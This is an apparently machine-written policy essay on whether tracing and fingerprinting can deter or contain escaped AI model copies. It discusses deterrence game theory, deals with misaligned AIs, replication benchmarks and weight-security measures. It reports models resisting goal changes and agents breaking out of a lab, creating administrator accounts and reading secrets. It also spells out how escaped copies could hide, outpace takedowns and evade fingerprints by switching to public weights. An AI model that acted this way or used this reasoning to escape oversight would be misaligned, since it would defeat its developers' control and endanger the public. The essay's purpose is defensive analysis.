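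Nye still thinks imperfect attribution deters to some degree. Attackers don't know how much investigators can find out, and Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, regards this risk as the basis of deterrence in cyberspace. Rid and Buchanan add that governments investigate harder when the damage is greater, so the search for an escaped copy of a leading model would probably be well funded. But these arguments concern governments and criminals, and may apply quite differently to an AI system, to people who might help or host it, and to developers who could be liable for what it does.

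### What an AI system would have to believe

Tracing can deter an AI system from escaping only if all of these are true:

- The system has goals that escape would serve.
- It knows about tracing.
- It expects tracing to work.
- It has something to lose.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that an AI system whose goals differ from its owner's would have reason to resist shutdown or retraining, since either would stop it from achieving those goals. They cite tests in which existing models resisted attempts to change their goals. The incidents of 2026 fit this argument less well. METR concluded that OpenAI's agents were mainly trying to learn how a test was scored, and an agent with that aim may give no weight to what later happens to a copy. Anthropic's models had been told that they had no internet access. A model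 that believes it is in an exercise has no reason to expect real consequences, so a threat of tracing would probably not have restrained it.

It is easier to assume that a model knows about tracing. Fingerprinting research is public, and recent training data probably includes some of it. A developer could also teach its models about tracing directly. *Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025) suggests training a model on documents about any agreement it makes with its developer, and the same technique would work here. But teaching a model how tracing works would also teach it what to hide to avoid being traced.

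A well-informed model would have good reasons to doubt that tracing works, since providers can't inspect encrypted machines and some hosts ignore takedown notices. But deterrence depends on what the model believes, so one that overestimated tracing might stay anyway. A developer could encourage that mistake by exaggerating its ability to trace copies, but a model that noticed would have less reason to trust the developer's promises, including any promise of a reward for staying.

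### When tracing changes the choice

Suppose that staying free is worth 100 to a model, being caught is worth 0, and not escaping is worth *u*. If *p* is the chance of staying free after an escape, escaping is worth 100*p* on average, and the model leaves if that is more than *u*. If tracing lowers *p* from 50 to 40 percent, the choices are:

| Value of not escaping | Without tracing | With tracing |
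|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | Escapes | Escapes |
| Between 40 and 50 | Escapes | Stays |
| Above 50 | Stays | Stays |

Nobody knows *u* for any real model. If every value from 0 to 100 were equally likely, tracing would change the model's choice one time in ten. The real share may well be smaller, because the values probably cluster at the extremes. A model that shares its developer's goals gains little or nothing by leaving, and a model that expects deletion has little reason to stay.

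The range also shrinks if the model would be satisfied as long as any one copy survived. Salib and Goldstein think that copies with identical goals might act as a single decision-maker. Suppose the model plans to make five copies, and each independently has the same chance of staying free as before. Tracing then lowers the chance that at least one survives from about 97 percent to 92 percent, so it changes the choice only if *u* is between 92 and 97. Tracing would have more effect if finding one copy often exposed the rest.

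If a model learns that its developer will replace it on Friday and delete its weights, not escaping might be worth only 5 to it. Tracing would then have to push the chance of staying free below 5 percent to change its choice, and nothing in the record of takedowns and scans suggests that it could. Salib and Goldstein make the same point about legal penalties: the threat of being shut down doesn't deter an AI system that already expects to be shut down. They compare this to capital punishment, where a court can't deter someone already condemned to death from committing another crime.

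The model might have more reason to stay if it cared about its goals rather than its own survival and expected its replacement to share those goals. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* proposes varying the training between generations so that misaligned models (those with goals their developers do not want) can't count on their successors to share their goals. This is meant to make cooperation with humans more attractive by comparison, but it could also make escape more attractive, since waiting for the successor would no longer serve the model's goals. Storing the old weights seems safer because it makes replacement less final.

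A different developer offers its model computing time for the model's own projects if it stays. If the offer is worth 45 to the model, it stays with tracing but leaves without it. An offer worth 55 would be enough even without tracing. Tracing therefore reduces the offer needed from just over 50 to just over 40, which may be its most useful effect on an AI system. But the model has to believe the offer. If it sees a 70 percent chance that the developer will keep its promise, and staying is otherwise worth nothing, an offer of 45 is worth only 31.5 and the model leaves with or without tracing. The developer would have to promise about 57 with tracing, or 71 without it.

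### Giving an AI system something to lose

Nye uses "entanglement" to mean that an attack would also damage something the attacker values. He thinks a Chinese attack on the American power grid would hurt China's economy, while North Korea, which trades little, has less to lose. Salib and Goldstein want the law to entangle AI systems with people in a similar way.

The argument begins with a game in which humans and AIs can each attack the other or leave it alone. For humans, attacking includes shutting an AI down or retraining it. The numbers used in the game are illustrative.

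| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack and each gets 1,000, although each would get 3,000 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

A legal right not to be deleted might produce peace between humans and AIs, but this depends heavily on the payoffs. In Salib and Goldstein's example, the right lets humans make AIs work for them but limits how badly humans can treat them. AIs that obey get 1,500 and humans get 3,500, so AIs prefer obeying to a mutual fight, and humans still prefer exploiting AIs to leaving them alone. If a one-sided attack brings 3,999 instead of 5,000, however, no version of the right produces peace. Humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to make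 obedience worthwhile, which would leave them with less than the 3,000 they get by leaving AIs alone. Humans could also withdraw the right once it became a burden, and the AIs would expect them to.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. An AI could, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing power. Each trade leaves both sides better off, and over many trades the gains could exceed what either side would win by attacking. But mutual attack remains a stable outcome in their model, because each side will still attack if it expects the other to.

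These rights would raise *u* and give a court something to take away. Salib and Goldstein suggest that an AI should keep its contracts and property only while it refrains from using its resources to become more dangerous to people. A law could also take them away if the AI copied its own weights, and a fingerprint would help show that a copy came from a particular model. But Salib and Goldstein don't settle how to tell one AI from another. A court would need to decide whether the original should lose its property because of what an escaped copy did.

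An AI with property could buy the means to overpower people. Salib and Goldstein accept that this could happen, but expect the rights to prevent more conflicts than they cause. Their argument assumes that moderately powerful, misaligned AIs would almost certainly fight people without those rights. If conflict without rights is much less likely than that, the AIs' extra power is a stronger objection to the proposal.

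Trade could also keep the peace on terms that are bad for humans. In the model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), an AI that doesn't care about humans and has strong bargaining power leaves them below their baseline, even if it depends on them completely.

### Deals and threats without new laws

A developer could bargain with a model without waiting for legislation. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* focuses on deals that a few developers, researchers or funders could arrange themselves. Stastny and colleagues think the best candidates are AIs that conspire against people but are too weak to have a reasonable chance of taking over the world. Such an AI might accept payment for revealing its misalignment and cooperating, because its alternatives are poor, while one that could take over would probably refuse. Transformer's *Making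 deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports the argument that an AI without cooperative options has only uncooperative ones left.

The payment needed to satisfy an AI depends on what it wants. If each extra unit of resources matters less to it than the last, a modest guaranteed payment may be worth almost as much to it as a great deal of power. An AI that always values twice the resources twice as much would need a far larger payment.

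Commenters on the post disagreed about whether escape is a good alternative. One doubted that an AI with superhuman programming skills could successfully betray its developer. Another replied that it could copy out its weights, pay for processors or hack into them, and improve itself until it became dangerous. Tracing directly affects the bargain, because an offer looks better to the AI if an escaped copy would have worse prospects.

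Getting an AI to trust the offer is harder, because an AI can't currently enforce a contract. Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, treats the credibility of human promises as a separate problem. Commenters suggest paying part of the reward early. They also worry that an AI that admits to being misaligned gives humans information they could use against it. An offer for not escaping avoids that risk, since the model only has to stay where it is. But the developer would have trouble telling whether the offer had made a difference.

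The timing of an offer matters too, because a model that expected to negotiate a settlement after escaping would have more reason to escape. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines an AI with so many back-up copies that humans couldn't destroy them all without something like shutting down the internet, so they might have to share power with it. If staying free is worth 100 and a copy that investigators catch can still negotiate a settlement worth 20, then escaping with a 40 percent chance of staying free is worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 20 = 52. That is more than escaping was worth without tracing in the original example.

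One commenter objects that any deal with a misaligned AI breaks the rule against negotiating with terrorists. Another answers that refusing ransoms discourages kidnapping, whereas refusing a deal doesn't remove a model's unwanted goals. This answer is fair for a model that still runs on the developer's servers, but much weaker for a copy that escaped to bargain from a stronger position.

Developers could also try to make capture worse than deletion. A commenter describes an AI that makes 10 paperclips if it cooperates, or 100 if it betrays people and succeeds. The commenter proposes making failure as bad for the AI as possible. With a 40 percent chance of success, the AI would cooperate only if failure were worth less than −50 paperclips to it. Deletion is worth 0, so the developer would have to threaten something the AI considers much worse.

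Others in the discussion call this immoral and dangerous, and one quotes Carlsmith, who argues that AIs may matter morally and that threats between powerful agents could lead each to destroy what the other values. The objection seems right, because a policy meant to prevent one kind of catastrophe shouldn't depend on a credible threat to cause another.

### Whether tracing should be secret

A model that knows about tracing can prepare for it, for instance by planning to rent machines that the provider can't inspect. Such precautions take time and money, and a copy that stays in storage to avoid detection does no harm while it's there. But the same precautions also make the copy harder to find later.

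Human hackers have reacted to exposure in different ways. Rid and Buchanan report that the operators of the Careto spying campaign dismantled it within an hour of a public report. Two other campaigns disappeared although the reports on them named no suspect or country, so exposure can end a campaign without full attribution. A Chinese military unit exposed in a 2013 report paused the reported activity for 41 days and kept it below normal until nearly 160 days after exposure. The operators of NetTraveler, another campaign, moved their control servers to Hong Kong and carried on. An escaped copy seems more likely to move than to give up, since it has no ordinary job to return to.

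If tracing is secret, copies don't learn what to hide, but a method that a model doesn't suspect can't affect its decision to leave. Suppose that announced tracing lowers a copy's chance of staying free from 50 percent to 45 percent, while secret tracing lowers it to 40 percent because copies don't take precautions. The announcement deters models for which *u* lies between 45 and 50. Secret tracing deters none, because models still expect a 50 percent chance, but it catches more of the copies that leave. If few models have a *u* in that range, secrecy is the better choice.

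A developer could announce that it uses tracing without explaining how. This might deter a cautious model, which, like a hacker, couldn't be sure what investigators know. But vague claims can fail to convince. After the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, Nye writes, the US government blamed North Korea without fully disclosing its evidence, and many technical experts were sceptical. A leak about American access to North Korean networks reduced the doubts but exposed an intelligence source. Rid and Buchanan generally favour publishing more detail, because it makes an accusation more credible and helps others defend themselves.

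An AI developer could also ask outside testers to hide harmless marked models on rented machines, then publish how many its investigators found without revealing how. Good results would be more convincing than a mere claim that it can trace escaped copies. A model that saw poor results would learn that escape was safer than it had thought, so the developer would have to decide in advance whether to publish them.

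Developers may also find it difficult to keep secrets from the model itself. An agent with the access that OpenAI's agents gained in July 2026 might find the planted prompts before it escaped. A developer that relies on secret marks should keep them off any system its agents can reach.

### People who might help or host a copy

People usually have more to lose than a model awaiting deletion. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2025), which reviews research on crime, concludes that the perceived certainty of punishment influences behaviour more than any other factor. This suggests that tracing can deter potential helpers if they know about it and believe it would lead to them.

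Suppose an employee values helping a copy at 100 if they get away with it, a conviction at −300, and refusing at 0. With an 80 percent chance of getting away with it, helping is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20. If tracing lowers that chance to 70 percent, helping is worth −20, and the employee refuses. The ten-point drop reduces the value of helping by 40 for the employee, whereas the same drop reduced the value of escape by 10 for the model.

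A fingerprint alone provides little of this certainty, because a match doesn't show that the machine's owner knowingly helped. Someone who plans to pass the weights off as a new model would worry much more about a fingerprint.

Some people would help an AI escape despite the risk of being traced. An activist who thinks the AI deserves freedom might accept a prison sentence, and a government that wants the model might protect those who host it. Fear of punishment does not deter every insider. Rid and Buchanan cite a review by the telecommunications company Verizon that counted more than 11,000 confirmed incidents in 2013 involving people with privileged access. Deterring helpers also doesn't stop a copy that can escape without human help.

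### Developers who could be liable

Developers may be easier to deter than AI systems or their helpers. They have assets, a known address and a business to protect, and they choose their security measures before anything escapes. Salib and Goldstein argue that a company gets the benefits of shutting down a misaligned AI while other people bear most of the risk that it fights back. Developers' incentives to prevent escape have a similar problem, because many of an escaped copy's victims would probably have no connection to the developer.

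Liability can make a developer take the victims of an escape into account, but only if someone traces the copy back to the developer. Suppose an escape would cause $100 million of harm and the developer could certainly prevent it for $30 million. If the developer expects a 20 percent chance of being identified and made to pay, its expected liability is $20 million, so it saves money by doing nothing. At 40 percent, its expected liability is $40 million, so prevention is cheaper. The prospect of being traced then leads the developer to prevent the escape, even if the model has no information about tracing.

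Courts could instead award damages greater than the harm. If a developer had a 20 percent chance of having to pay, damages would have to be five times the harm for its expected payment to equal the harm. Salib and Goldstein cite a proposal by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil for punitive damages and strict liability, under which a developer would have to pay even if it had taken reasonable care. However, a company can't pay more than it has, so liability gives a developer too little incentive to prevent an escape that could cause many times more harm than it could pay for.

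Liability also gives developers a reason to make their models harder to trace. A company might delete old versions of a model, keep its logs for only a few weeks, or choose not to plant a fingerprint. This would be harder if the law required developers to preserve the relevant logs and to deposit fingerprints with an independent body before using a model internally. Without such a law, the developers with the weakest security would have the most to gain from keeping poor records.

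## Whether tracing works against a copy that acquires its own compute

Deterrence fails if a model leaves anyway, and the escaped copy then needs processors to run on, often called compute. If it depends on one helper's server, finding that server may be enough to stop it. A copy that can rent, steal or talk its way onto new machines might survive many takedowns. The argument that tracing is nearly worthless against such a copy rests on four premises:

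1. The copy can run where nobody looks.
2. It spreads faster than people can remove it.
3. It can change enough that a fingerprint no longer recognises it.
4. It does serious harm before anyone removes it.

Some copies could keep running by hiding, spreading or changing, and if they did harm early, even removing every copy would come too late to prevent it. Whether a copy could do any of this depends on its abilities, so tests of AI systems' abilities are more relevant here than tests of fingerprints.

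### What AI systems have managed in replication tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, broke the problem down in 2025. According to AISI's *RepliBench*, an AI system needs four capabilities to replicate on its own:

- obtaining its weights from wherever the developer keeps them
- obtaining money or computing power
- installing itself on new machines
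- keeping its access to those machines and staying out of human control

AISI tested seven leading models on 20 families of tasks. The best model scored above 50 percent on 15 families, and on the hardest versions of 9. The score was the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so a model that succeeded in only 7 percent of its attempts would score just over 50 percent. The models were good at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency. They failed an identity check that required a selfie and a matching identity card, and they struggled to get model weights past realistic defences or to set up agents that would keep running.

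Newer models have long since overtaken these. AISI expected much better results on the identity check in particular, because image generators had improved since the test. It also tested each skill separately, so the results don't show whether a model could combine them.

A year later, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research (2026) tested hacking and installation together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told an agent to break into a server, copy a model's weights and a harness onto it, and get the new copy to answer questions.

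| Agent | Weights it copied | Success when it didn't refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% | 27% |

The researchers gave the Claude and GPT agents a freely downloadable Qwen model to install, while the agents' own weights stayed with Anthropic and OpenAI. The 81 percent measures how well Opus 4.6 can install a fairly small model on a machine it has broken into. It doesn't show that Opus 4.6 can get its own weights out or find a machine large enough to run them. Qwen3.6-27B did copy itself, but its weights were already on the machine where it started.

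The conditions also favoured the agent. Each server had one planted weakness that was easy to exploit, and none of the firewalls or intrusion detection that a real company would use. Each server also had suitable processors and stored its login details where a successful intruder could read them. The prompt named the server and instructed the agent to break in and replicate. Air and colleagues acknowledge these limits and describe the copying that follows a break-in as their main contribution.

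In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to others in the United States, Finland and India. Each new copy attacked the next machine, and the whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help after the first prompt. The researchers had prepared every machine, so the demonstration shows that a copy can carry on the original's work, but not that it could find its own targets. In a larger series of tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19 percent for the first copy to 9 percent for the second and 6 percent for the third. The later servers had different weaknesses, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall was due to the copies themselves.

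Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have studied the same question since 2024. In their early tests, two freely available models made running copies of themselves in 50 and 90 percent of trials. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the models did little more than copy and run files from a command line. That objection applies less well to the newer Fudan work in Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026), where the computer scientist Xudong Pan describes models that, with a little prompting, broke into remote computers and chose to copy themselves to get more resources. In one study, 11 of 32 models replicated in response to prompts like "prevent yourself from being killed". Such a prompt still pushes the model to replicate by giving it a reason to, though less strongly than Palisade's direct instruction.

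Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, describes another experiment, in which an agent had to complete three steps to copy itself. It found a weakness about 80 percent of the time, exploited it 53 percent of the time and then copied itself 88 percent of the time, using ready-made tools for the copying. Multiplied together, these rates give an overall success rate of about 37 percent. If real defences halved each rate, the agent would succeed less than 5 percent of the time, although an undetected agent could keep trying.

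All these tests measured whether models could replicate, or how they behaved after a prompt that encouraged it. Air and colleagues cite an AISI report that found no spontaneous attempts at replication, though the measured ability to replicate rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. An expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* said that malware had copied itself for decades, but knew of nobody who had done this with language models outside a laboratory. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, also calls the threat less novel than it seems.

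Experts cited in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals who use AI agents than about AI systems that escape human control. Criminals would probably use freely downloadable models, and a fingerprint match to one of those reveals little.

### Where a copy could run

Because providers can't read encrypted machines and no provider scans a private computer, an escaped copy could probably find somewhere to run unseen. The number of such places depends mainly on the copy's size. Qwen3.5-122B needs two Nvidia H100 processors, which together cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent. Qwen3.6-27B needs only one older A100, at $1 to $2 an hour, and Air and colleagues expect it to fit on the best consumer graphics cards. A one-terabyte model would need something like the eight-processor server described earlier.

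A copy that steals its compute must also find servers it can use. Few servers reachable from the internet have suitable processors, and fewer still also have a weakness the copy can exploit. Air and colleagues think finding them is probably the main obstacle to replication in the real world, but they didn't test this.

Acquiring compute is already getting easier for small models. Mint's *AI Models May No Longer Need Data Centres To Self-Replicate* describes research by Anthropic on whether models could spread to poorly secured household devices. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps. Stronger models such as GLM-5.2 completed all of them in simplified tests, particularly on smart appliances and Android televisions.

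This matters less for a copy of a leading model, which couldn't fit on a television without losing most of what made it dangerous. But the copy might use small models to find larger machines or to preserve its notes and passwords. Removing the large copy would leave the small models in place, and they wouldn't match a fingerprint of the large one.

Moving the weights is also fairly conspicuous. The files for Qwen3.5-122B are about 119 gigabytes and take about 16 minutes to transfer at one gigabit per second. Air and colleagues list other signs that could reveal a copy, including network scanning, unusual processor use and a new program that serves a language model. A hospital that sees all of these on a server for medical images should be suspicious. But a copy would stand out least at AI companies, which have the most suitable processors, because their staff transfer models and start such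 programs every day.

### Large operations are easier to find

One quiet copy may stay hidden for a long time, but an operation with hundreds of copies has many more chances to make a mistake. Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance per day of being noticed, independently of the others. A single copy would have a 74 percent chance of going unnoticed for a month. With 100 copies, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one is noticed on the first day. Shared payment cards or servers could then lead investigators to others.

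Running many copies is also expensive. At the rental prices above, 1,000 copies of Qwen3.5-122B would cost between $120,000 and $192,000 a day, and copies of a leading model would cost considerably more. An operation that earned this much would have customers and leave payment records. One that hijacked processors instead would have a thousand victims, who might notice that their machines had slowed down.

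This is a good reason to doubt that an escaped AI system could become very large in secret. But a copy doesn't have to grow to survive, and noticing an operation is easier than ending it. Hundreds of thousands of computers remained infected with the Conficker worm for years after it became famous.

### How quickly people would have to remove copies

Whether an operation grows depends on how fast it makes copies and how long they last. Suppose that the number of copies would double every 10 days if nobody removed any. To stop the growth, people would have to remove copies fast enough to halve the number every 10 days. If every copy runs the same daily risk of removal, whatever its age, a half-life of 10 days corresponds to an average survival of

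10 / ln 2 ≈ 14.4 days.

The average is longer than the half-life because a few copies last much longer than the rest. If copies survive for less than 14.4 days on average, their number shrinks. If they survive longer, it grows. In general, for a doubling time *T* and an average survival *L*, both in days, the expected number after *t* days is

*N*(*t*) = *N*(0) × exp[(ln 2 / *T* − 1 / *L*) × *t*].

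With 100 copies at the start and a doubling time of 10 days, this gives:

| Average survival of a copy | Expected copies after 30 days |
|---|---|
| 5 days | 2 |
| 10 days | 40 |
| 14.4 days | 100 |
| 20 days | 178 |
| Nobody removes any | 800 |

The survival time runs from when a copy starts until it stops, so it includes the time to notice the copy, identify it, find the host and persuade the host to act. Air and colleagues cite a figure from the security company Mandiant that organisations take a median of 10 days to detect an intruder. If that figure applied to escaped copies, again assuming constant risk, and each host removed its copy as soon as it noticed it, the number of copies would stay level. Any further delay would make that number grow.

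Faster replication would leave much less time to remove copies. In Palisade's tests each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. If the number of copies doubled every 50 minutes, people would have to remove the average copy within 72 minutes. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Palisade's simulator reaches about 13,000 copies in twelve hours at laboratory speed. That is an upper limit, because the simulator assumes an unlimited supply of vulnerable machines. In reality the time between copies would depend much more on finding a suitable machine than on transferring the files.

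A limited supply of machines also makes slow removal more useful than the simple formula suggests. Suppose the copies can reach only 1,000 suitable machines, free ones get harder to find as they fill up, and a machine becomes available again after someone cleans it. If each copy survived 20 days, the number of copies would level off at about 280. Reducing survival to 16 days would lower that to about 100, even though 16 days is still too long to eliminate them. If the owners also fixed the weakness that let the copy in, the supply of machines would shrink.

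A minority of long-lived copies can keep the total growing even when most copies are removed quickly. Suppose that 80 percent of new copies land with cooperative hosts and survive for 5 days on average, while 20 percent reach places that investigators can hardly inspect and survive for 100. More than half of all copies would be gone within 5 days, which would look like success, but the average survival would be 24 days and the number of copies would keep growing. Cutting survival on cooperative hosts from 5 days to 1 would lower the average only to 20.8 days. Halving survival in the places that are hard to inspect would lower it to 14 days, just enough to make the number of copies shrink.

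This is a reason not to focus a tracing programme on making easy takedowns faster. It also gives a copy an obvious reason to put more of its copies where takedowns are difficult. The calculation leaves out stored copies, which could restart the growth.

Copies are more likely to die out by chance when there are only a few of them. Even when copies survive for 20 days on average, longer than the 14.4-day limit, a single copy may disappear before it makes another. In this model, it and all its descendants eventually die out 72 percent of the time. The chance that every copy and its descendants die out is about 20 percent when starting from five copies and about 4 percent from ten. Responding quickly to the first copy could therefore be worth far more than the same effort a month later, but nobody will be looking for that copy unless an alarm went off when the weights left.

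### Changing enough to avoid recognition

An escaped copy might fine-tune itself or disguise its weights. Researchers know much less about how well fingerprints survive disguise than about how well they survive ordinary fine-tuning. But either change takes computing power and time, and could damage the copy's abilities.

Palisade's experiment suggests an easier way to avoid recognition. In a minority of successful runs, the agent noticed that the same model was available on Hugging Face and, without being prompted to, downloaded it from there instead of copying the weights from its own machine. Opus 4.6 did this most often. An escaped copy of a secret model couldn't download its own weights this way, but its harness could switch to a public model.

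The substitute would probably be less capable than the original, so switching to it would be a real loss. But it might still be good enough for fraud or routine hacking, so the operation could continue after the developer had removed every copy of the original's weights.

The copies in the experiment also varied in how they arranged their files, started the model and transferred the weights, so a search for one particular set-up would have missed many of them. But the weights stayed the same, and anyone able to read the files could have identified them with a simple checksum. The variation in set-ups is therefore only weak evidence that a copy can become unrecognisable.

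### Harm before removal

The Hugging Face incident shows how early harm can come. OpenAI's agents broke in three days after they reached the internet and eight days before the alert that began the company's response. An escaped copy moving at the same speed would finish a similar attack well within the 14.4 days of the growth example. Tracing could then help the victims understand the attack and prevent the next one, but it would be too late to stop the first.

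Larger harms may take longer to prepare, which leaves more time to remove the copy. If a copy has the same risk of removal every day, the chance that it is still running after *D* days is exp(−*D*/*L*), where *L* is its average lifetime in days.

| Preparation needed | Still running if average survival is 20 days | Still running if average survival is 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 95% | 90% |
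| 5 days | 78% | 61% |
| 30 days | 22% | 5% |
| 60 days | 5% | 0.2% |

Halving a copy's average survival time hardly affects its chance of completing a crime that takes a day to prepare, but it makes a two-month project that depends on one copy about 20 times less likely to succeed. If twenty independent copies each needed 30 days and survived 10 days on average, there would still be a 64 percent chance that at least one finished. Copies that share their work would do better, because a new one could take over where a deleted one stopped.

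Some harms also build up gradually. If a copy would steal $10,000 a day for 20 days, removing it after 10 days prevents half of the $200,000 loss. Removal can therefore protect later victims even if it comes too late for the first. Harm before removal would make tracing nearly worthless only if a single early act caused most of the damage.

### Weak, middling and highly capable copies

All four premises depend on the copy's abilities, so tracing might work well against one escaped model and fail completely against another. The doubling times below are illustrative.

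| Copy | Doubling time without removal | Average survival must stay below | What tracing could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60 days | 87 days | Probably removal, unless people protect it |
| Middling | 10 days | 14.4 days | Fewer copies, and sometimes removal |
| Highly capable | 1 day | 35 hours | Warning and attribution, but hardly removal |

A weak copy can run on a server that someone gives it and perhaps rent another with a stolen account. But it fails identity checks, can break into only badly neglected machines, and doesn't know how to disguise its weights. Ordinary abuse complaints and court orders could keep up with it, since people would have almost three months to remove the average copy. A human helper could make it much harder to eliminate by keeping backups, although investigators could then pursue the helper.

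A middling copy earns or steals enough to pay for several servers and can break into some that have processors. It moves when it receives a warning and keeps a few copies where scans can't see them. The result then depends on factors such as how soon victims report an attack and whether hosts cut off a machine before notifying the customer. Tracing is most valuable here, because cutting average survival from 16 days to 13 would turn slow growth into decline.

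A highly capable copy might find unknown software flaws in well-defended systems, run companies through people who don't know whom they work for, and train successors that a fingerprint can't match. With a limit of 35 hours, a single takedown notice could use up most of the time. The copy might also stay small and prepare quietly on a few ordinary-looking machines. Tracing would very rarely remove such a copy, though it could still warn potential victims and help the developer find the flaw that let the model out.

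The whole argument depends on which kind of copy is most likely to escape. In AISI's tests, renting a server was easier for models than getting weights past realistic defences. This suggests that a model able to escape from a careful developer without help could also get its own compute, and would be at least middling in capability. Weak copies would come mostly from careless developers or from people who stole the weights.

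However, escaping doesn't make a model more capable, and it may make it less so. The copy loses the developer's data centres and has to use whatever processors it can get, while defenders can use thousands of processors and models at least as good. A copy that counts as highly capable inside its developer's data centre might perform only moderately well on a few rented servers. The defenders' advantage lasts only while the copy has little compute, which is another reason to look for it early.

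### Last resorts after a global spread

If tracing and takedown failed and copies spread around the world, governments might consider much more drastic measures. Vermeer (2025) examines three in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND. He assumes the AI system threatens human survival or the continuity of the US government, and considers only measures with global reach that the United States could take quickly and alone.

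The most destructive option is an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion in space that can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A building with metal walls and no windows weakens the field tenfold, so data centres might suffer less damage than the power grid and the equipment people need to fight back. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

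Shutting down the internet would be less violent but probably incomplete. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- Twelve organisations, nine of them based in the United States, run the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. If all of them stopped, most lookups would probably fail after a day, but an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly.
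- The largest network companies could withdraw the routes that tell other networks where to send data. The US government would need control over nearly all of these companies at once, and many are abroad.
- People could physically disconnect cables and exchange points. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some important groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but more than 1,000 exchanges exist, along with private and satellite links.

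These measures would make it harder for copies to spread and coordinate, but would not delete any. People would still have to find and remove the copies without using the internet.

Vermeer's remaining option is specialised AI. One kind, which he calls "digital vermin", would spread through computers and use up the processing power that the hostile system needs. Another would hunt for that system and delete it. The second kind could use whole data centres, while the hostile system would have to find processors wherever it could. But it might need so much independence to succeed that people could lose control of it as well. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the alternatives, though still highly speculative.

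Tracing would matter even here. A hunter has to recognise what to delete, and a fingerprint would help it avoid deleting legitimate models, as long as the hostile system hadn't changed too much. Vermeer also notes that if authorities can identify specific targets, they would probably do better with measures such as cutting the power to one group of data centres. Knowing where most of the copies run could therefore give a government an option between doing nothing and damaging much of the world's infrastructure.

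His conclusion that existing tools may offer no effective solution applies to the extreme case he set out to study, in which the AI system is already spreading globally and time is short. Local measures might still work against a few dozen copies, and he expects that agreeing on plans with other countries beforehand would make more options available. He concludes that it is imperative never to reach the extreme case, which makes prevention the priority.

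## What preventing escape achieves and where it fails

Weights are easier to guard than most secrets because they are very large and few people need to read them. RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, assumed that the weights of leading models take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice or stop. It added that most uses of a model don't require free access to the full weights, so a developer can provide the model's answers through a restricted interface and keep the weights private. The main difficulty is that customers expect a commercial model to be always online, which limits how far its developer can isolate it.

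### Four barriers

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed public design that combines four barriers to protect model weights from the best-resourced governments. It is a first draft, meant to help developers reach that level of security by 2028 or 2029.

The first is isolation. Servers that hold weights sit in "weight enclaves", on a network with no internet connection. Only software that staff have tested and cryptographically signed can run there, and AI agents run their experiments on other machines.

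The second is a limit on outgoing data, which the draft puts in the hardware at the edge of each enclave. An intruder who becomes an administrator can often change a software limit, but a hardware limit still holds, even if nobody notices the intruder. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes by any method.

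Encryption makes a copied file useless to anyone without the key. A model can't run on encrypted weights, so Thiergart and colleagues want only the AI processor to decrypt them, using keys held in a part of the chip that the surrounding computer can't read. Current chips don't fully achieve this. On Nvidia's Blackwell processors, for example, memory protection depends partly on the host computer's processor. Where the keys are kept also matters. If the key to the weights had been among the secrets that agents read at OpenAI on 19 July 2026, encryption would have achieved little.

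The last barrier is requiring more than one person to approve critical operations on the weights. This stops a single bribed or careless employee, but it stops an AI agent only if the agent can't produce the approvals itself. While cleaning up after the July incident, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. On such a system, a rule that any two administrators can approve an export would give almost no protection, so approval should require something physical that a person holds.

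### How long a terabyte takes to leave

Suppose 10 gigabytes of unexplained data leave a developer's servers each day. If all of it were weights, a terabyte of weights would take 1,000 / 10 = 100 days to leave. At 1 gigabyte a day it would take 1,000 days, by which time the model would probably be out of date.

Compression shortens this, and so does a smaller model.

| What leaves | Size | At 10 GB a day | At 1 GB a day |
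|---|---|---|---|
| A one-terabyte model | 1,000 GB | 100 days | 1,000 days |
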